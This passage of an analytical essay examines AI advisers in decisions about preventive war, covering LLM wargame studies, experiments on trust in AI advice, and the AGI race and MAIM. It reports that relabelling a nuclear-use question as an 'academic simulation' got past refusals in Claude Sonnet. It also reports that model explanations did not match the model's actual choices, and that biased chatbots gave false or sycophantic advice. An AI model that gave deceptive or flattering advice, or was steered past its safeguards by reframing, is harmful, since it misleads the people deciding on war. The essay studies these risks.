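A model's explanation may not describe what produced its decision. Payne had the models write their assessments first and showed them these before they chose, so the text could at least influence the choice, but often it didn't. In the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 accurately described how its opponents were exploiting its restraint but did not change its behavior.

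Touchent found that launch recommendations were less common in responses that used moral words. In English runs of the winning version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 1 of the 13 runs where it used such words and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. Considering the victims may have led the model to hold back, or it may equally have been inclined to hold back already and then produced the language that usually accompanies restraint. When Alpha was losing, Sonnet once wrote that the question was "moral, not strategic" and still recommended a launch.

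The experiment with English and Japanese reasoning is stronger evidence, because the decisions changed when Touchent changed the reasoning. But it shows only that the reasoning affects the decisions, not how. Some models also reason in a hidden stage, possibly in another language, before they write anything visible.

### Knowing that it is a game

Launching missiles in a board game does not show that a person would do it in life, and the same may be true of a model. The framing also affects whether a model answers at all. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about using nuclear weapons, so Touchent called the exercise an academic simulation. Claude Sonnet then recommended a launch in 93 per cent of the English-language runs in which the sides were tied.

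Which of these behaviours would appear in real use is harder to predict. A military staff might well describe a real decision as a planning exercise, and the model would have no way to check. The refusals are therefore weak protection, and launch rates in games might predict the model's behaviour in such cases better than they seem to.

Playing a leader also differs from advising one. Payne's models saw the results of their decisions and had reputations to protect, while the advisers in the other two studies answered a single question and were not told what happened. Each study used only one role, so none can show whether a model would be bolder in the other. A single question also leaves out much of what advisers do. When Jensen and colleagues let the models reject every listed option, the models did so in 12 of 64 escalation responses, usually proposing a combination of the listed options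 or one of them with conditions attached. Touchent's models could not ask Alpha's leaders whether they would rather lose than destroy Beta.

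## Whether human hesitation would survive AI advice

A language model's recommendation to attack does no harm unless somebody acts on it. The Americans who proposed attacking the Soviet Union had to persuade presidents who could reject the idea as wrong, doubt that war was coming or fear the consequences. Those presidents also heard from advisers who disagreed, and they didn't have to accept anyone's framing of the choice. An AI adviser, meaning a system that recommends actions but leaves the decision to a person or body, would leave a president free to refuse on any of these grounds. Whether he would still refuse depends on how much he trusts the adviser, and perhaps on whether his opponent has one too.

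### How readily people follow AI advice

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which strictly dominated the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. Human advisers with a financial incentive also swayed people, but significantly less. The chatbot was just as persuasive when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest.

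Officials may be harder to sway. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too much, in national security decisions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the United States Military Academy had better-calibrated views of AI than the general public and were less prone to automation bias. This suggests that training helps. According to the same study, though, some of the danger comes from decisions at the top of a military organisation rather than from operators who trust a machine too much.

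People don't always do what an AI adviser recommends. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played three bargaining games in groups of three. In one game an AI volunteered recommendations, in another it commented on the player's own ideas, and in the third it could act for the player. The same model filled all three roles, and it bargained better than people do. Players seemed to gain most by letting it act, because they then didn't have to decide which advice to follow. Filtering the advice cost them money in these games. In a decision about war, that step might be the main safeguard, but a government that judged its procedures by results like these would have a reason to remove it.

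### Moral refusal

Truman called preventive war the weapon of dictators, and an adviser's calculations could hardly have changed that conviction. Eisenhower's restraint over nuclear weapons was more fragile, since he did not share the nuclear taboo but worried about how people who did would react. A leader like him has less reason to hold back if he thinks other people no longer share the taboo.

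Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, found something similar on a small scale. Their 241 participants played in groups of four, and each had 20 tokens, worth ten euro cents apiece, to keep or put into a group account. Every token in the account paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so for each token contributed, the contributor lost 0.6 and the other three gained 1.2 in total. People contributed 9.53 tokens on average when nobody could use AI, and 7.39, about 22 per cent less, when they could not use it themselves but knew that others in the group might.

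These participants had seen no AI advice. Their own idea of a decent minimum contribution did not change significantly, but their estimate of what most others would consider decent fell from 8.64 tokens to 6.61. The evidence for this change in the perceived norm is much stronger than the evidence for the fall in contributions, which is barely statistically significant. A norm of restraint between governments may not behave like a norm about small sums of money, but it also depends on each side believing that the other still holds it.

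A sycophantic adviser, which tells people what they want to hear, could weaken moral objections more directly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that, in experiments on personal conflicts, people who consulted a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the conflict. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. Its answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often than a non-sycophantic model's did. The simple calculation for preventive war also leaves out the enemy's losses, and a leader who already wanted to attack might never hear about them from such an adviser.

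### Doubt and fear

Presidents could doubt the case for attack because nobody knew the chance of a later war. A forecast from a trusted AI may be harder to doubt. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) tested how people respond to predictions of their own behaviour, using a version of Newcomb's problem. A player takes either Box B alone or Box B and a second box that holds a sure reward. The contents of Box B depend on what a predictor expected the player to do. Since the player's choice can't change those contents, taking both boxes always yields more. In the first study, 200 people were more likely to give up the sure reward when the predictor was an AI than when it was a random system.

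In a later study, an AI that always predicted that people would take both boxes seemed to grow more accurate over time because more people did what it predicted. A forecast of war could come true in a similar way if a government believed it and prepared to fight, and the enemy interpreted those preparations as the start of an attack.

Because an AI adviser is always available, it is also easier for an official to keep asking until it gives the answer they want. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation. If the rate is 1 per cent and each answer is independent, an official who asks a hundred times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one such recommendation, and can show it to the president without the other answers.

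Fear of the aftermath might survive better, because an AI adviser could count the deaths from fire and fallout that American war planners left out of their estimates. But it could also give a president false confidence by offering one precise number where Carl Kaysen had given a wide range.

Some of the consequences that worried the National Security Council in 1950 could not be expressed as numbers, such as the moral effect on Americans of having started the war. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) quotes a warning by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", which could cause a slow catastrophe. An adviser that works mainly from what it can measure would tend to leave out such consequences, repeating the omission that the council tried to correct.

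The speed of AI advice is another problem. Eisenhower turned down similar proposals in 1953 and 1954, with months to reconsider in between. A president who gets advice quickly can still take his time, but he may be afraid to if he thinks the enemy's AI adviser may already have recommended a strike. Similarly, in Schelling's model of warning systems, each side had to become jumpier when the other did.

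### Rival advisers and sceptical clients

George Kennan and General Anderson held competing views of Stalin, and the State Department disowned Francis Matthews's speech at once. If several departments consult the same model, a president may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Suppose each of three departments has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly recommending an attack. All three would make that mistake together less than 1 per cent of the time if their errors were independent, but 20 per cent of the time if they all passed on the same model's judgment.

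Consulting different models would bring back some disagreement. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two models what to do in their contribution game, 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant advised giving nothing in 95 runs. Gemini 3 Fast advised giving nothing in 43 and giving all 20 tokens in 54. In ten runs, Gemini's answer also described the conflict between the player's own interest and the group's. Describing that conflict is more useful to a decision-maker than giving only a number, because it shows which judgment he has to make for himself.

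Rival advisers may also distort their advice to offset each other. If a president splits the difference between two advisers, each has a reason to exaggerate. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes a forecasting game in which people act as city managers and can hear from a company's AI, a personal AI or a human expert. One part of the experiment compares plain advice from the company's AI with advice meant to counteract the outside source.

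A president who did not think in terms of payoffs was also partly protected from people who did, because they had to persuade him in his own terms and many were bad at it. Language models are good at restating an argument for a particular listener, so a president who cared about American ideals might hear the case for attack made in terms of those ideals. Matthews had tried this in Boston and failed, but he had only one speech in which to make the case.

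### When both sides take advice

Advisers could have talked both players in the New York experiments out of cooperation that paid them both well. The worry is that AI advisers could do the same quickly and in many conflicts at once, because every party would have a competent one.

In *AI Advice and Cooperation*, Aharon, Ploner and Soraperra (2024) had 500 people in the United States play a prisoner's dilemma once, against another person. Each player got 5 points if both cooperated and 2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 7 and the cooperator got 1. Most of the players first had four minutes with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now old. The researchers had told the chatbot to promote either cooperation or defection. All of these players knew that their opponent had the same chatbot. Some also knew about its bias and that their opponent knew about it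 too.

The regression estimates imply the cooperation rates below. The last column gives the average points if players in each group meet at random.

| Chatbot | Players know its bias | Cooperation | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79% | 4.5 |
| Promotes cooperation | No | 79% | 4.5 |
| Promotes cooperation | Yes | 90% | 4.8 |
| Promotes defection | No | 54% | 3.9 |
| Promotes defection | Yes | 26% | 3.0 |

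The chatbot that promoted defection gave correct advice to any player who cared only about points, but when all the players had access to it, they earned less than players with no adviser.

The researchers had expected that warning players about the bias would protect them, but the warning made the effect stronger, probably because players expected their opponents to follow the chatbot and did not want to cooperate alone. In the model of David Kreps and his colleagues, small doubts sustain cooperation. Private briefings can't remove those doubts, but an adviser that both sides know they share comes much closer to doing so.

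However, the group without a chatbot was unusually cooperative. An earlier experiment with the same payoffs found 50.6 per cent cooperation, and only the players who knew that the chatbot favoured defection cooperated clearly less than that.

Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*, gave only one player in each pair an assistant. It ran on Llama 3 8B, a small model, with no instructions about which choice to promote. The assisted players cooperated 28 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for players in the same role when neither side had help. Of the assisted players, 62.7 per cent followed the assistant's suggestion. Each group had only about 50 players, so the results are compatible with anything from almost no effect to a fall of nearly 40 percentage points. The unassisted opponents knew about the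 assistant but cooperated about as often as players in pairs without one.

In a separate trust game, though, Shen and colleagues found that only 53 per cent of second players expected an AI-assisted partner to cooperate, compared with 82 per cent when nobody had an assistant. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that people made choices that reduced payoffs in all five games when their partner was an AI, including when a person had delegated the decision to it. Atella-Suri and Kube note that this happened only when people knew about the AI. In their own experiment, the possibility of AI advice was enough to cause an adverse reaction.

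Two good advisers can also fail their clients by giving incompatible advice. In a second game, Atella-Suri and Kube gave each of four people 20 hours to divide between a private and a joint project. Each hour in the private project yields 1, and the joint project gives every member 1.6 times the smallest contribution. If all four put in 20 hours, each gets 32, and if nobody contributes, each gets 20. If three put in all 20 hours and the fourth puts in nothing, the three get 0 and the fourth gets 20.

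Gemini recommended contributing the full 20 hours in 95 of 100 runs, while ChatGPT recommended contributing none in 81. Four people who all followed Gemini would usually do very well, but if one of them followed ChatGPT instead, the other three would usually lose everything. If each of the others will contribute either everything or nothing, contributing 20 hours is worthwhile only when the chance that all three contribute everything is above 62.5 per cent (20/32). If they decide independently, each has to be about 86 per cent likely to contribute everything. An adviser therefore needs to know which model is advising the other side, and governments would have good reason to keep that secret.

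*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a different loss, in which people gradually hand control to AI systems because competition pushes institutions to work and make deals faster. It does not claim that correct advice ruins cooperation in a dilemma, but its point about competition applies to hesitation, since a government that pauses for human doubts may fear falling behind one that doesn't. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The handover could also stop earlier if governments agreed to keep certain decisions slow.

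### What a good adviser could do

None of this shows that an AI adviser must recommend defection or attack. A competent adviser would first find out what its client wants. Take the dilemma with payoffs of 5, 7, 2 and 1, and suppose a player values each point the other player gets as much as *w* points of their own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 5 + 5*w* and defecting is worth 7 + *w*. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 1 + 7*w* and defecting is worth 2 + 2*w*. If *w* is above ½, cooperation is better in both cases. An adviser that recommends defection without asking about *w* has assumed that *w* is low.

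The chatbot that Aharon and colleagues set to promote cooperation falsely told one player that cooperating would maximise the player's own earnings. An honest adviser could have asked how much the player cared about the other person, or explained what both would earn if both followed the same advice. Honest advice might produce less cooperation than the false claim, but it would give the player an accurate picture of the risk.

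Advice can also increase cooperation without anyone rigging it. *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (Babin and Chauhan, 2026) found that advice from people and from AI both made players more generous or cooperative. Advice increased the probability of choosing the best joint strategy in a stag hunt by 14 per cent, and contributions to a public good by 19 per cent. Human advice worked better, and players were willing to pay more for it. The human advisers talked more about norms, while the AI tended to guide players through the reasoning and to bring up risk and strategy. This weakens the general claim that AI advice makes people selfish, though it also suggests human advisers convey something an AI leaves out.

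A good adviser would say that *q*, the chance of war, is a guess and show how the recommendation changes with it. It would also treat waiting as a decision the government can revisit. In the earlier example, a war now would kill 5 million Americans, a later war would kill 50 million, and the chance of a later war is 20 per cent. Suppose the government can wait a year and then decide again, by which time attacking would kill 8 million Americans. If the government knew for certain by then whether the enemy was going to attack, the expected toll of waiting would be 1.6 million deaths (20 per cent of 8 million), far fewer than the 5 million from attacking now.

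Real intelligence is less reliable. Suppose it detects a coming war 70 per cent of the time, and wrongly reports one in 10 per cent of the cases where none is coming. The expected loss in millions is then

0.2 × 0.7 × 8 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 50 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 8 = 4.76,

still slightly less than 5. If the detection rate is only 60 per cent, the loss rises to 5.6 million and attacking now looks better. An adviser who showed a president this calculation would be directing him to spend money on intelligence, and to ask how anyone knew the detection rate.

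An adviser could also recommend steps that make an attack unnecessary, such as inspections, weapons that can survive a first strike, or Schelling's suggestion of paying to improve the other side's warning system. It could also refuse to recommend an attack, but refusal alone is a weak safeguard. Touchent got round it just by relabelling the exercise, and a determined official could turn to a different model.

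AI advisers should be compared with the actual human advisers of the Cold War, flaws included. An AI adviser that asked Anderson for the source of his invented figure of five Soviet atomic bases might have ended the discussion, and one that checked the supply of bomb material would have found a gap in Edwin Paxson's bombing study. Human hesitation also had limits. Eisenhower refused preventive war, but his administration approved the nuclear war plan SIOP-62.

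Hesitation can be dangerous too, as Britain found in the 1930s. An adviser trained never to recommend force would be useless to a government that really was about to be attacked. A president needs an adviser who can help distinguish such a case from that of the Soviet Union in 1950, and the studies of AI advice in games don't test whether AI can do this.

### Preventive attack in the race for advanced AI

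The old argument for attacking first has reappeared in writing about AI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human abilities, could lead to war. If AGI would radically change the balance of power, a state might fight to secure that advantage or to deny it to a rival. The paper sets out the conditions that make such an attack more or less tempting. RAND developed this working paper into *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

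*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, rivals sabotage that state's AI project, using anything from a covert cyberattack to a physical strike on datacentres. The paper argues that sabotage is relatively easy and that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

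*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on MAIM, describes it as an analogue of mutually assured destruction. But nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack, whereas MAIM threatens a response to building something, which is close to Anderson's definition of an act of war. MAIM also depends on AI projects staying vulnerable, while Wohlstetter and Schelling looked for stability in weapons that an enemy could not destroy. A state that expects sabotage has reason to hide or protect its datacentres, and its rival then has reason to strike before that work is finished.

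An adviser to either government would have to examine the same four premises as in 1950. The first, that conflict is coming anyway, is even harder to assess now. The Soviet Union had at least tested a bomb, whereas nobody can be sure what AGI would do or how a government would use it. Hendrycks and colleagues consider preventive conflict much more likely than Burdette and Demelash do. According to RAND's research summary, *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, the uncertainty might make preventive action especially tempting or discourage leaders from taking great risks against an unclear danger.

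What an AI adviser says about AI could itself affect whether leaders hesitate. The newsletter Import AI draws a dilemma from RAND's analysis. Explaining to policymakers how powerful AI may become helps them prepare for it, but leaders who believe AI will transform the world have more reason to attack a rival's project. An adviser can say how uncertain the prediction is and avoid presenting the most dramatic outcome as the expected one, but it can't solve the dilemma by concealing what it knows.

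As in Powell's model of bargaining, the speed of the change is crucial to the second premise, that the rival is gaining. An adviser would therefore have to say whether it expects AGI to bring one decisive jump or a series of smaller advances that both countries can match. A lead in research becomes a lead in military power only if the country can turn the research into something an army can use.

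The third premise is that acting now does less harm than waiting. Sabotage would kill far fewer people than the wars Anderson had in mind, but it could start a larger war, and engineers can rebuild a datacentre. If domination by a rival with AGI would be as bad as that larger war, sabotage is worthwhile only when it lowers the chance of domination by more than the chance that it starts the war. For example, the government should not launch a cyberattack that would cut the chance of domination from 10 to 8 per cent but has a 3 per cent chance of starting the war. The government therefore needs its adviser to estimate both of these effects, as well as whether the attack would succeed.

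The fourth premise, that no agreement can remove the danger, depends partly on what each government wants. In the report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND also modelled the choice of whether to speed up AGI development, weighing the perceived benefit of being first against the perceived risks. A simple example shows how those risks can change the game. Suppose getting ahead alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a race between both countries 2, and falling behind 1. Suppose also that racing endangers both countries, for example through loss of control of the AI, and that this danger lowers the outcome's value to each by *k*, whether one or both race.

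If the rival races, a country gets 2 − *k* by racing and 1 − *k* by holding back, so it should race. If the rival holds back, it gets 4 − *k* by racing and 3 by holding back. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when *k* is below 1 and a stag hunt when *k* is above 1. In the stag hunt, each country should hold back if it is sure enough that the other will. Verification is much more useful in this case, because a government that can see its rival holding back has a selfish reason to do the same.

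Some critics of MAIM prefer to build on that possibility. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States against trying to win the race or slow it. They would make American society and its AI industry more resilient, prepare to counter an adversary's new military capabilities, and keep as many options open as possible. Like protecting bombers, which Wohlstetter argued for, this strategy reduces what an enemy can gain by moving first and doesn't depend on knowing when the danger will arrive. It costs money whether or not AGI appears, and it may not be enough if the first country to build AGI gains an overwhelming advantage.

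An AI adviser might also have a conflict of interest that Anderson and Kaysen did not. The company that built it could be a competitor in the race, and might own the datacentres that a rival would attack. Disclosing this may not help much. In the study by Greubel and colleagues, participants followed the bank's chatbot just as readily after learning of the bank's interest.
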